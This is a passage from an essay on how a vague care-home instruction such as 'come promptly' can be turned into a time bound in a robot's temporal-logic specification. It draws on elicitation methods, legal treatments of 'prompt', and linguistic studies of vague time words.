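Too many questions would irritate people. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020), a Pepper robot visited places such as a kitchen and a library and asked which actions were allowed in each. The researchers arbitrarily set a limit of three questions per place to avoid annoying people. Three answers would narrow 320 seconds only to 40. Pepper asked about permissions, such as whether it could talk quietly, and the experimenter typed the answers. The study therefore did not test how many questions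 about time a resident would tolerate.

Similar questioning can find the form of a formula as well as its numbers. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) keep a list of all candidate formulas that fit the answers so far. Their program finds an example behaviour that satisfies one candidate but not another and asks whether it is acceptable, so each answer eliminates at least one candidate. In one case, a robot had to deliver each object before picking up another. The program found the right formula after 16 judgements with a plain-language hint that each pickup required a delivery, and after 20 without it. Across 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, the program needed ten initial examples and, on average, fewer than seven more.

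However, another program played the user and always judged correctly. A resident would sometimes be wrong, and one wrong answer could remove the right formula from the list. The logic is also a version of LTL without numerical time bounds. Roy and Huang describe an earlier method by Linard and Tůmová that learns STL formulas, but it needs a teacher who can tell whether a proposed formula is correct and give a counterexample if not. That is too much to expect of most residents.

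A rating gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. If a resident rates several waits from 1 to 5, a designer can sketch the whole curve of ratings against waiting time, and linguists use similar ratings to study vague time words. Someone must still decide whether a 3 counts as compliance. Sucker and colleagues considered letting people give an instruction, see when the work started and then rate the timing. This would have been closer to real waiting, but it requires many trials for each instruction, and they could not collect enough data.

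Another option is to ask people which of two outcomes is better. This is most useful when reducing the delay would make something else worse. A resident can say whether it is better for the robot to arrive in 90 seconds with spilled soup or in 150 seconds with a full bowl. Residents can also say whether waits of 60 and 240 seconds for two people are better than 180 seconds for both, a comparison for which the different versions of fuzzy "and" gave different results. However, comparisons do not set a deadline, because they rank waits without identifying which ones break the norm.

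Learning from comparisons is an active research area. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies it to temporal logic. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites work on expressing user preferences in STL.

### Letting the robot ask for the missing number

People who give instructions in ordinary words may not notice that they have left out a time limit. Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL*, present DialogueSTL, a program that translates an instruction into STL and asks about the parts it cannot fill in. For "Turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", in a simulated grid world, it proceeds as follows:

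1. It splits the sentence into "turn on the lamp", "and" and "pick up the cube", and matches each part with a condition or operator.
2. It combines these into nine templates.
3. It asks whether the robot must turn on the lamp first. The answer "yes" rules out six templates.
4. It looks in the instruction for the missing details, such as time limits and which cube to pick up, and asks the user for any it does not find.
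5. It chooses a formula that is true of the user's demonstration but false of the same demonstration cut short.

The resulting formula, F[0,15](lamp on ∧ F[0,10] cube in hand), means that the robot must turn on the lamp within 15 seconds and have the cube in hand within another 10. Cutting the demonstration short gives the program negative examples without further demonstrations. This assumes that people demonstrate no more than the task requires. The negative examples help to identify what the robot must do, but not how fast it must do it.

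DialogueSTL asks the user for the time limit with the question "In how many seconds should the robot complete the task?" In the experiments, a simple program with access to the correct formula played the user, and its reply for picking up a purple cube was 12 seconds. A person who had said "promptly" would have no such formula, and would probably find it easier to answer a yes-or-no question such as "Would three minutes be all right?"

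DialogueSTL found the exact formula for 72% of the test instructions on average, compared with 20% for an earlier translator called DeepSTL. But it failed every time on conditional instructions, and "when a resident calls, come promptly" is conditional. For "If gate is open, close it", it most often produced F[0,10](open → closed). An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. The corresponding formula for the care robot, F[0,10](call → arrive), is therefore true if nobody is calling at some moment in the first ten seconds, and the robot could ignore every call after that. The correct formula needs G at the front.

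Mohammadinejad and colleagues started this work before the recent large language models appeared, and they report preliminary evidence that such models translate instructions well. Getting the form of the formula right may therefore no longer be much of a problem, but even a perfect translator would need a source for the time bound.

### Workshops and the "within" clause

A care home may prefer to settle its norms before the robot arrives. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose a method for doing this with users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. They call the results SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The group chooses principles such as privacy and autonomy, connects them to things the robot can do, and writes a simple rule for each connection. It then looks for cases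 in which following the rule would cause harm and adds exceptions for them. The curtain norm began as a rule to open the curtains on request, and its clauses about undress and distress are exceptions added later. The group keeps revising a rule until further changes no longer seem to improve it.

The method seems well suited to time limits. If somebody proposed that the robot must answer every call within two minutes, a carer could point out that the robot would sometimes have to leave another resident half dressed. The group could then choose a longer limit or add an exception. But none of the example rules in Townsend and colleagues has a time limit.

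The time limits appear when engineers write the rules in a form that a program can check. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023), the curtain rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 3 seconds of the request. The paper gives no reason for that number. Rules in its language have the form "when this happens, then do that", and "within" adds a deadline. "Unless" introduces an exception, and "otherwise" states what the robot must do if it misses the deadline. For example, one rule requires a health check within 30 seconds and, failing that, a call to the support team. F[0,k] alone has no such fallback. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a similar rule gives a system 2 minutes to explain a change it has made.

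Calinescu and colleagues do not explain their limits of 2, 4 and 10 minutes either, although the project that built the robot worked out its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Whether a design is acceptable can depend on these limits. In one of their examples, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall, and more than four minutes pass before it calls for help. The checking program reports a violation and the engineers have to change the design, which could have passed under a longer limit.

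A workshop could record who proposed each limit and why. Staff who later wanted to change the 3-second rule would then know whether it reflected the user's patience or the speed of the robot's arm. The group could also keep a vague word and let the user decide how strict it is, as Assadi and Inverardi do with the threshold for "dressed".

### Asking a language model

A designer with no time for workshops could ask a language model how soon "promptly" means. Models are trained on a lot of text by people who use such words, so their answers might reflect common usage.

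*TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller et al., 2025) tested four models on time expressions about the past. Each model received a list of household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen at 20:27, and answered questions about them. Some of the 3,300 questions gave an explicit date or period, some used expressions such as "yesterday", and the rest used the vague expressions "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". To score the vague questions, the researchers surveyed 50 native speakers about each of seven types of event. The models scored 0.84 on average for explicit references, 0.58 for expressions such as "yesterday" and 0.39 for vague ones. Larger models did not do better on vague questions. The smaller of two Llama models scored 0.45, the larger 0.41 and GPT-4 0.42.

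The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. If the speakers' median rating for "a long time ago" is 0.75 when Tom ate the risotto a week earlier, a model gets 0.75 for answering "yes" and 0.25 for answering "no". Even the best answer scores less than 1, while a correct answer to a question with an explicit date earns full marks. The four models also date from early 2024 and are far behind current ones, and "recently" does not set a deadline. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would interpret "promptly".

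Even a model that predicted such surveys perfectly would only predict what people in general say, and the residents of a particular home may be frailer or more patient. The model's answer would be more useful as a starting point for questions. If it put the limit between 160 and 240 seconds, repeatedly halving the range would narrow it to 10 seconds after three answers instead of five. If the answers all pointed to one end of the range, the program could widen it again.

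Sucker and colleagues chose not to use a language model even to interpret the wording of instructions, partly over concerns about consistency and transparency. Those concerns are stronger when the model chooses the deadline, because how long a resident waits should not depend on how someone phrased the prompt.

### When people give different answers

Suppose five residents say that the longest waits they would call prompt are 60, 90, 120, 180 and 300 seconds. There are several ways to turn these answers into one bound:

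| Method | Bound | Residents who would call an arrival at the bound late |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | 60 s | none |
| Median | 120 s | two |
| Mean | 150 s | three |
| Most lenient answer | 300 s | four |

One unusual answer can change the mean a lot. If the most patient resident had said 900 seconds, the mean would be 270 seconds, longer than any of the other four would accept. The median would still be 120. For this reason, Sucker and colleagues mainly use the median when they combine curves.

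The choice also affects the shape of the combined curve. Each of the five residents has a crisp deadline, with satisfaction of 1 before it and 0 after it. Averaging their satisfaction at each moment gives a curve that falls in five steps between 60 and 300 seconds, so "prompt" seems to be a matter of degree, although none of the residents treats it that way. Taking the median gives a crisp deadline at 120 seconds and hides the disagreement. The individual answers are worth keeping, because a designer cannot tell from a combined curve alone whether individuals are unsure or are sure but disagree. Sucker and colleagues also suggest dividing users into groups when their expectations differ too much for one curve.

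If the robot can tell who is calling, it can use each resident's own bound. This avoids the problem until two residents call at once or someone asks for a bound the robot cannot meet. It also gives residents a reason to exaggerate their urgency. When the scheduler maximises the product of satisfactions, someone who draws a steeply falling curve tends to get help before a neighbour who honestly drew a gentle slope. The median is harder to manipulate. A resident whose real limit is 60 seconds cannot lower a median of 120 seconds by claiming a limit of 10.

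Nurses and relatives also have a stake in the bound, since nurses have to step in when the robot is late and relatives may worry more about delays than the residents do. The Pepper robot in Ayub and Wagner records conflicting answers as an interval. For instance, after getting different answers about talking quietly in a library, it stored a range from 0 to 0.5, where 0 means "not permitted" and 1 means "permitted". An interval preserves the disagreement, but the robot still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

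Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to resolve every disagreement. They recommend identifying what people agree on, using it to define the remaining dispute, and adopting a policy for cases that nobody can settle. Here all five residents accept a wait of 60 seconds and reject anything over 300, so they need a policy only for the waits in between. They might choose the strictest answer for falls and the median for everything else, and review both after a month with the robot, since their first answers were based on imagined waits.

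## Leaving "promptly" to be judged by the circumstances

The robot will have to apply whatever time limit the residents agree on to calls that nobody at the workshop imagined. Suppose they settle on 120 seconds, and the trip to the bedside takes 80. An idle robot could wait 40 seconds for no reason and still comply, while a robot helping another resident down the stairs could comply only by letting go of them. Someone who says "come promptly" wants the robot to set off as soon as it reasonably can, given how urgent the call is and what else the robot is doing. Replacing "promptly" with 120 seconds drops that instruction and keeps only a rough estimate of how soon a robot following it would arrive.

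Lawyers have long argued about the same choice, which they describe as one between rules and standards. A rule sets a fixed condition, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. A standard uses general terms, such as "take reasonable care", and somebody has to judge how it applies to each case. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill in a grocery store. The law requires the store to take reasonable care instead of setting a limit such as three minutes, so the time allowed for cleaning up depends on the circumstances.

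### What it costs to decide in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a comparison of costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right conduct in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what a standard requires before they act, and whoever judges them afterwards has to do so again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a care home spends 40 hours of staff time on choosing and testing a set of time bounds. A nurse can then review a call in one minute by comparing the delay with the bound, whereas judging the same call under a standard takes 15 minutes. At 14 minutes saved per review, the home recovers the 40 hours after 172 reviews, which takes nine days at 20 reviews a day. It may never review enough calls made during floods to recover the time spent on setting bounds for them. Deciding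 in advance is therefore worthwhile for calls that are frequent and similar, and a standard is better for rare or unusual ones.

Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose meaning is settled only after they have acted. This matters less for a robot if its program can weigh the circumstances in a fraction of a second, but the nurse and the resident still have to weigh them for themselves.

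Kaplow separates how detailed a norm is from when it gets its content. The 120-second bound fits the robot on the stairs badly because it is simple, not because somebody chose it in advance. A longer list of bounds, with separate entries for idle and busy robots, would fit better. If numbers are crude, that is therefore at least as much a reason to make them more detailed as to use a standard. The case for a standard is strongest where nobody foresaw the circumstances, or where they are too rare to be worth listing.

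### "Promptly" in contracts

Contracts often use "promptly", and a judge may have to decide afterwards what it required. *The Problem with "Promptly"* (Oregon REALTORS, 2025), written for estate agents, gives the usual common-law reading as "within a reasonable time", considering all the facts of the case. In its example, a seller must promptly pass on documents to the buyer, but a family emergency takes the seller to a remote house with no internet. The seller posts the documents within minutes of getting home, which is the day before the sale closes. The buyer can reasonably say that the wait was too long to be prompt, even though the seller can reasonably reply that nobody could have done it faster. A resident on the floor and the robot's manufacturer could have the same argument over whether the robot acted promptly.

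Adams, in *A Nuance of Vagueness*, suggests that "promptly" often causes less trouble than this. The context may make the time constraints so clear that there is little room to dispute what the word requires, whereas "substantial" can leave the parties unsure where on a spectrum the limit lies. A call after a fall is presumably one of the clear contexts.

To avoid disputes, the standard forms from Oregon REALTORS define "promptly" as "as soon as practicable, but no more than 2 business days". Under this definition, a seller who is at home with the documents can't wait until the second day, and even a seller with a good reason for the delay, such as being stuck elsewhere, breaks the contract once two business days have passed.

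### How the US Supreme Court put a number on "prompt"

In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that when police arrest someone without a warrant, a judicial officer must decide "promptly after arrest" whether they had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for suspicion. The Court set no time limit, and *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) dealt with the consequences. Riverside County in California combined the probable cause decision with arraignment, an early court hearing on the charges. It held both within two days, not counting weekends and holidays, so someone could wait in jail for up to five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. The lower courts had ordered a limit of 36 hours.

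The Supreme Court divided five to four. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that "prompt" had not given enough guidance, and that the resulting lawsuits had left federal judges overseeing local jails. The majority chose 48 hours, but mainly as a way to settle who must prove what:

- Up to 48 hours, the prisoner has to prove that the delay was unreasonable, for example because the police were looking for evidence to justify the arrest, acted out of ill will, or delayed for the sake of it.
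- After 48 hours, the government has to prove that there was an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance. An intervening weekend does not count, and neither does the time needed to combine hearings.

A 30-hour delay can therefore be unlawful, and a 60-hour delay can be lawful. A county that keeps to 48 hours is safe from challenges to its system as a whole, but not from a complaint about a particular case. A regulator could likewise approve a care robot design whose delays stay under some limit, and still find a particular delay under that limit too long.

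Justice Scalia dissented and proposed 24 hours, also as a presumption that the police could rebut. Scalia argued that some outer limit is necessary because the state controls many of the causes of delay. If California had only one magistrate for these decisions, a prisoner might wait a year even if nobody wasted any time, and the decision would still not be prompt. In support of 24 hours, Scalia noted that nearly every court that had set a limit based on arrest procedures had chosen that number, and that Riverside's own district attorney estimated that nearly 90% of cases met it. The other three dissenters wanted the decision as soon as the police had completed the administrative steps of the arrest, without a fixed number of hours.

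Much of the gap between 24 and 48 hours comes from a disagreement about which reasons justify delay. The majority let the county delay in order to combine hearings, while Scalia accepted only the time needed to complete administrative steps and find a magistrate. That time depends on "helicopters and telephones", as Scalia put it, but they don't change which reasons count. A care home could likewise first decide which reasons excuse a delay, and then measure how long a robot needs to arrive if it delays only for those reasons.

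### A deadline with reasons attached

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a more flexible deadline. Its Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires an organisation to report a breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A report made after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. An organisation can send missing details in phases, so an unfinished investigation is a weak reason for not reporting. A company that processes data on another organisation's behalf must notify that organisation "without undue delay", with no limit in hours.

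Lawmakers may soon change the 72-hour deadline. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it to 96 hours and to require reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

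All these arrangements combine a duty to act with a number, but they differ in what follows when the time runs out:

| Source | Duty | Limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon REALTORS | as soon as practicable | 2 business days | the contract is broken |
| Riverside, majority | as soon as reasonably feasible | 48 hours | the government must prove an extraordinary circumstance |
| Riverside, Scalia | no delay except for administrative steps and finding a magistrate | 24 hours | the police must show unforeseeable circumstances |
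| GDPR, Article 33 | without undue delay | 72 hours, where feasible | the organisation must give reasons |

### What vague times are good for

Most uses of "promptly" never lead to a dispute. In those cases, the word only has to bring people's actions close enough together. Klein and Rovatsos take an example from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which Ann asks Bob to fetch a blue book on topology. Ann and Bob disagree about which books are blue, but the word "blue" still narrows the search enough to help Bob. In Klein and Rovatsos's simulated meetings "in the morning", agents tend to arrive near the middle of the period they each count as morning. A meeting succeeds if both agents are present at the same time, so they don't have to agree on when morning begins.

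The agents' success rate tended to fall when they kept their original intervals, but gradually rose to about 80% when they shifted them slightly towards their partners' usual arrival times. In other runs, the agents had no instruction to adjust and learned only from rewards, which were highest for a meeting without a wait and lowest for a wait without a meeting. Their intervals became reasonably stable only when they adjusted to the average of all their partners rather than to each partner in turn. Klein and Rovatsos conclude that vague terms make communication robust because they work well enough without full agreement on boundaries.

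The one agent that still succeeded about 80% of the time with a very different interval is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its final interval was steps 8 to 17, while the others had steps 1 to 10. Under the stated rules, it would usually arrive around step 12 or 13, after the others had left. The 80% is a running total, so it probably reflects earlier rounds, when the intervals were closer.

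Mutual adjustment is riskier in a care home than in the simulation, because residents who get used to a slow robot may stop expecting a fast one. The simulation also leaves out context.

### Writing the cap and the duty as one formula

A robot can follow the definition in the Oregon contracts quite literally. Let "able" be true whenever the robot has no accepted reason for delay, and "going" whenever it is on its way at a safe speed. With a cap of K seconds, the norm becomes

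G(call → ((able → going) U[0,K] arrive))

where U[0,K] is STL's "until" with a time limit. After every call, the robot must arrive within K seconds, and at every moment before then it must be on its way if it is able. In the terms of Soldà and colleagues, arriving is an achievement obligation, and going whenever able is a maintenance obligation.

Let K be 300 seconds and the trip take 80:

| What the robot does | Arrival | F[0,120] | F[0,300] | Cap plus duty |
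|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off at once | 80 s | met | met | met |
| Stands idle for 30 s, then goes | 110 s | met | met | broken |
| Helps someone down the stairs for 150 s, then goes | 230 s | missed | met | met |
| Helps other residents for 280 s, then goes | 360 s | missed | missed | broken |

No single deadline could produce the last column, because any deadline that allows 230 seconds also allows 110.

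Another advantage of the duty is that a robot breaks it as soon as it stands still while able to act, long before the cap runs out. The cap is still necessary because a robot that always has an accepted reason for delay never breaks the duty. If a home buys only one robot for a hundred residents, the robot could always have such a reason, like Scalia's single magistrate.

A designer who prefers the GDPR's approach can let the robot be late if it explains itself:

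G(call → ((able → going) U arrive)) ∧ G(call → F[0,K] (arrive ∨ explain))

Here the robot must arrive within K seconds or tell the resident and a nurse why it can't. Its duty to come continues after K seconds. The presumption in *Riverside* is harder to translate, because it concerns who must prove what, and a trace records only what happened. A program could approximate it by reporting every arrival after K seconds to a nurse, who would treat it as a violation unless the log recorded an emergency.

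In all these formulas, much of the vagueness now lies in the word "able". The staff have to decide whether the robot may finish pouring tea before it answers a call, and whether it may drop off a newspaper on the way, a case similar to the county's combined hearings. The answers will depend on the call, since pouring tea can excuse a delay in fetching a blanket but not in responding to a fall. People can probably answer these questions more confidently than they can say whether 220 seconds is prompt. But their answers form another list of rules, and the robot will ignore any good reason for delay that isn't on the list, such as a frightened resident who won't let go of its arm.

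### Letting a language model judge

If a reason arises that nobody listed, the robot could describe the situation to a language model and ask whether to leave at once. Older models did poorly with vague time words, but Patel and colleagues tested something closer to this task. They asked 26 models for the "reasonable" amount in 25 legal situations, such as how many weeks a building project may overrun, and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. About half of those people also gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal amounts.

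The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of the human ones, and on building delays the two did not differ significantly. But the models varied much less. Nearly all answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a variable standard as an invariant rule. A robot that consulted such a model might get the fixed number its designer was trying to avoid.

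The models also tended to favour institutions over individuals:

| Reasonable amount (median) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

In a care home, the same tendency might favour the home over the resident, although none of the questions was about care. The experiment also asked for a bare number, gave little context and told the models not to show their reasoning, so it provides little evidence of how well a model would weigh one resident's needs against another's when given a detailed description. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), by contrast, argues that models, properly used, improve on current methods enough to justify careful use in legal practice.

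Even with a good model, someone would have to specify whose conduct sets the standard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that courts judge a person's "reasonable care" by what they would expect of other people, and argues that they cannot do the same for an AI's decisions. It suggests that, where performance is measurable, regulators could start by requiring AI to match humans. For the care robot, that would mean arriving as soon as a carer in the same position would. But a carer might be able to leave someone safely holding a banister for a minute, and a robot perhaps could not. Comparing robots only with other robots would avoid that problem, but if most robots were slow, a slow response would count as reasonable.

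### Knowing beforehand what counts

The main objection to a standard is that neither side knows in advance what it requires. The robot can't tell whether a nurse will later accept its reason for a delay, and a resident on the floor doesn't know when to stop waiting and shout. The majority in *Riverside* hesitated to read a specific time limit into the Constitution, but set one because of this problem.

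A cap solves much of the problem for the resident, who knows that something has gone wrong once 300 seconds have passed. A published list of accepted reasons does the same for the robot's designers. If the robot's sensors and task records determine when "able" is true, a program can check the formula against a model of the robot before anyone installs the robot. If a language model replaces the list, the designers lose most of that assurance, because a slightly different description of the same situation might produce a different answer.

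The home can also measure how unpredictable its standard is. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines giving a set of reasonable interpreters the same rules and the same record of an AI agent's actions, then counting how many find that the agent complied. The outcome is fairly predictable if nine out of ten agree, but not if they split evenly. Two remedies are to rewrite the rules and to restrict how interpreters may read them, much as legal conventions restrict judges. Before the robot arrives, a home could run this test with its nurses on some invented calls, and clarify the list of accepted reasons wherever the nurses disagree.

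A numerical limit can come later, when there is evidence to support it. Scalia thought the Court had been wise not to set a limit in 1975, when it had little data, and in 1991 he relied on the cases judges had decided since. A care home could start with the duty and a cap, have nurses review the delays, and set tighter bounds for common kinds of call once the nurses' judgments show a pattern. The first residents would bear the risks of that uncertainty, as prisoners did between the two decisions, so the initial cap should not be too generous.

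## Whether one number can match what people mean by a time word

A single bound k can match what people mean by "promptly" only if the word allows about the same delay in every use and stops applying at a definite point. Linguists and psychologists have collected evidence on both conditions for other time words, such as "recently" and "for a while". The first condition fails badly for these words. The second is harder to judge, because ratings averaged across people can form a gradual curve even if each person has a sharp limit.

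### How far the event stretches the word

Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, ran two experiments on words such as "soon", "recent" and "just". People read sentences about everyday acts and estimated, as a number, the time between the act and the moment of speaking. Their estimates were larger for acts that people do rarely and for acts that take a long time.

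Kenneweg and colleagues measured this effect. Their survey covered six events (brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and a marriage) and four expressions ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago"). For each event, 100 native English speakers rated how well each expression applied at seven elapsed times. For example, they read that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated the statement "Tom had his birthday recently." The researchers converted the resulting 16,800 ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

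Their model, P_Adv(P_Ev(t)), separates the event from the word. The inner function takes the elapsed time t and works out how far back the event lies by the standards of that kind of event:

P_Ev(t) = ½(1 + erf(t/(σ√2)))

Here erf is the error function, which makes the result climb from 0.5 for an event that has only just happened towards 1 for one long past. The spread, σ, sets how slowly it climbs, and each event has its own. The outer function is a bell curve that belongs to the word:

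P_Adv(x) = exp(−½((x − m)/s)²)

For "just", the best fit has centre m = 0.48 and width s = 0.04. If Tom brushed his teeth an hour ago, the inner function gives about 0.526, because the spread for brushing teeth is 935 minutes, and the outer function then gives 0.52. If Tom's sabbatical ended an hour ago, the inner function is still close to 0.5, and the outer function gives 0.88, the highest value the fitted model can give "just".

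The fitted numbers also imply how long each word lasts before its value drops to 0.5:

| Event | Spread (minutes) | "Just" drops to 0.5 after | "Recently" drops to 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 935 | 64 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Birthday | 314,830 | 15 days | 31 days |
| Vacation | 396,579 | 19 days | 39 days |
| Sabbatical | 798,494 | 38 days | 78 days |
| Year abroad | 1,240,803 | 59 days | 121 days |
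| Marriage | 2,334,869 | 110 days | 228 days |

The largest spread is about 2,500 times the smallest, so no single cut-off for "just" could serve both toothbrushing and marriage.

In every row, though, "recently" lasts about twice as long as "just", because in the model an event can stretch or shrink the time scale but cannot change the shape of a word's curve. If "promptly" worked the same way, a designer would need one curve for the word and one scale for each kind of call. Kenneweg and colleagues point out that this saves work, since sixteen events and sixteen expressions need 32 functions, whereas a separate curve for every pair would need 256. They also fitted separate curves for comparison, and both versions had an average error of 0.20. They measured that error against each person's rating, so part of it presumably reflects disagreement among the raters, which no single curve could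 remove.

The model can also produce an exact limit, but only if someone chooses a cut-off. Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials*, use the model to answer questions about smart-home records, such as "Did Tom just brush his teeth?" A database query needs a definite start and end, so they choose a cut-off and accept every elapsed time between the first and last points at which the model's value reaches it. With the numbers above, "just" lasts 16 minutes for toothbrushing at a cut-off of 0.8, 64 minutes at 0.5, and about two hours at 0.2. The ratings don't determine which cut-off is right. An engineer who surveyed people about "promptly" to find a value for k would also have to choose one.

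Another difficulty is that each new event needs its own spread. Schmidt and colleagues estimate this spread from the event's usual duration and frequency, but only for household events that happen daily and last minutes or hours. Somebody also has to enter the duration by hand.

### The situation and the speaker

The same expression can also cover different lengths of time in different situations. In *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, Cao and Schuster (2025) showed people a man in an airport queue next to a sign with the expected waiting time. Participants divided 100 points among phrases the man might use, such as "I'll be here for a bit" and "I'll be here for a while". "For a bit" got 56 points on average when the sign showed 15 minutes and only 8 when it showed 45. Other participants saw a woman who felt unwell and was going to lie down, with a timer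 running on her phone. In that scene, "for a bit" got between 35 and 48 points for times from five minutes to an hour. The groups were small, with 17 and 15 people after exclusions, but the difference between the two scenes is large.

In the airport queue, "for a while" first matched "for a bit" at about 30 minutes. A robot that used that threshold for "a while" would wait half an hour before knocking on a resident's door again.

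Cao and Schuster then tested whether listeners adjust to one person's habits. They split 60 new participants into two groups. When the sign showed 30 minutes, the first group always heard the man in the queue say "for a bit", and the second always heard him say "for a while". The first group also heard "for a while" at 45 minutes, and the second heard "for a bit" at 15 minutes, times that suited those phrases. Afterwards, everyone divided points among the phrases again.

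After hearing five examples of each phrase, each group favoured, at 30 minutes, the phrase it had heard used for that time. To compare the groups over the whole range of times, Cao and Schuster fitted a smooth curve to each person's ratings for each phrase and measured the area under it. The area for "a bit" minus the area for "a while" was larger in the group that had heard "a bit" at 30 minutes (t(55) = 3.48, p < 0.001).

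Cao and Schuster's preferred explanation is that the listeners learned this speaker's threshold. Earlier experiments on words such as "many" and "probably" left open whether listeners had instead decided that the speaker was bad at judging quantities. Here the speaker can read the exact waiting time on a sign, which rules that out. But Cao and Schuster describe two other explanations that their data can't exclude. The first group also saw longer waits, about 29 minutes on average against 17, so its members may have judged each wait against the others they had seen. Or both groups may have adapted to the situation and what was relevant in it, rather than to the speaker. Cao and Schuster think the first is less likely because it requires an extra step of reasoning, and they doubt the second because earlier work on words for uncertainty found that listeners learn about particular speakers.

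If they are right, a robot could learn how a particular resident uses "promptly" from a handful of remarks, and the resident could learn how the robot uses it. If a robot always takes five minutes after saying "I'll be there promptly", people learn to expect five minutes, which makes its announcements more useful. But five minutes might not satisfy a resident who asks the robot to come promptly, because the resident is then the one using the word.

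### How soon people want a robot to respond

Studies of how long people will wait for a robot mostly cover the wait before its first word or movement. Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How Quickly Should a Communication Robot Respond?*, found that preferences peaked at a delay of one second. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding User Perceptions of Robot's Delay, Voice Quality-Speed Trade-off and GUI*, found that people ordering a robot to carry a trash can preferred a one-second delay to no delay or a delay of two or three seconds.

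Peng and colleagues tested delays of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds with a service robot in a bank. The 94 participants watched videos filmed from the customer's point of view and clicked to "speak" each line. Satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.1 at two seconds and 3.5 at eight. It was highest at four seconds when the customer asked about the bank's products and at two seconds when the customer made small talk. The researchers suggest setting a different threshold for each kind of conversation, but their evidence for this is weak. Each combination of delay and conversation had only 11 to 14 participants, the overall effect of delay was marginal (p = 0.06), and the effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of conversation (p = 0.43).

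A second part of the study suggests that people may not notice a measured difference in delay. Participants compared two versions of the robot, one with a better voice and one that answered faster. In conversations about products, the first took an average of 5.8 seconds to answer and the second took 3.4. Across both kinds of conversation, 28 people thought the slower robot was faster, 42 couldn't tell, and 24 got it right. The better voice may have made the wait seem shorter. F[0,k] depends only on the actual wait, so two robots with identical waits could leave residents with different impressions of how promptly they came.

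Faster is not always better, either. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the assistant was deliberating, though the long waits frustrated some or made them doubt its reliability. By contrast, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that in spoken conversation with virtual characters, longer delays lowered engagement and perceived competence and made people less comfortable. Perhaps people expect written answers to take thought but spoken replies to come quickly.

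A formula with only an upper limit can't express a preference for a short pause before a reply. F[1,4] reply could, because it requires a reply between one and four seconds after the request. A minimum delay would make no sense for a robot on its way to someone who has fallen, so the lower end of the interval should depend on the action too.

These results say little about how soon a robot should arrive. Even the pilot by Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues (2024), in *Is there Really an Effect of Time Delays on Perceived Fluency*, in which 17 people played tic-tac-toe with a humanoid robot, stopped at ten seconds. They do suggest treating a call as two obligations, one to answer and one to come:

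G(call → F[0,2] reply) ∧ G(call → F[0,k] arrive)

Shiwa and colleagues proposed a similar idea on a smaller scale, in which the robot uses a conversational filler to let the listener know it intends to respond. The robot studies give some basis for the 2 in this formula but none for k.

### Why averages cannot show whether the limit is sharp

Even for one kind of call in one home, "promptly" might have no sharp limit. The fitted curves for "just" and "recently" fall smoothly, but that alone doesn't show that the limit is gradual. Averaging the five residents' sharp deadlines also gave a falling curve, and such an average can exactly match the curve for a gradual limit.

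Take five people who count an arrival as prompt up to 30, 45, 60, 90 and 120 seconds respectively, and give it 1 before their limit and 0 after it. Now take five others who all share one gradual curve:

| Delay | Ratings with five different sharp limits | Ratings with one shared gradual curve | Average in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 from everyone | 1 |
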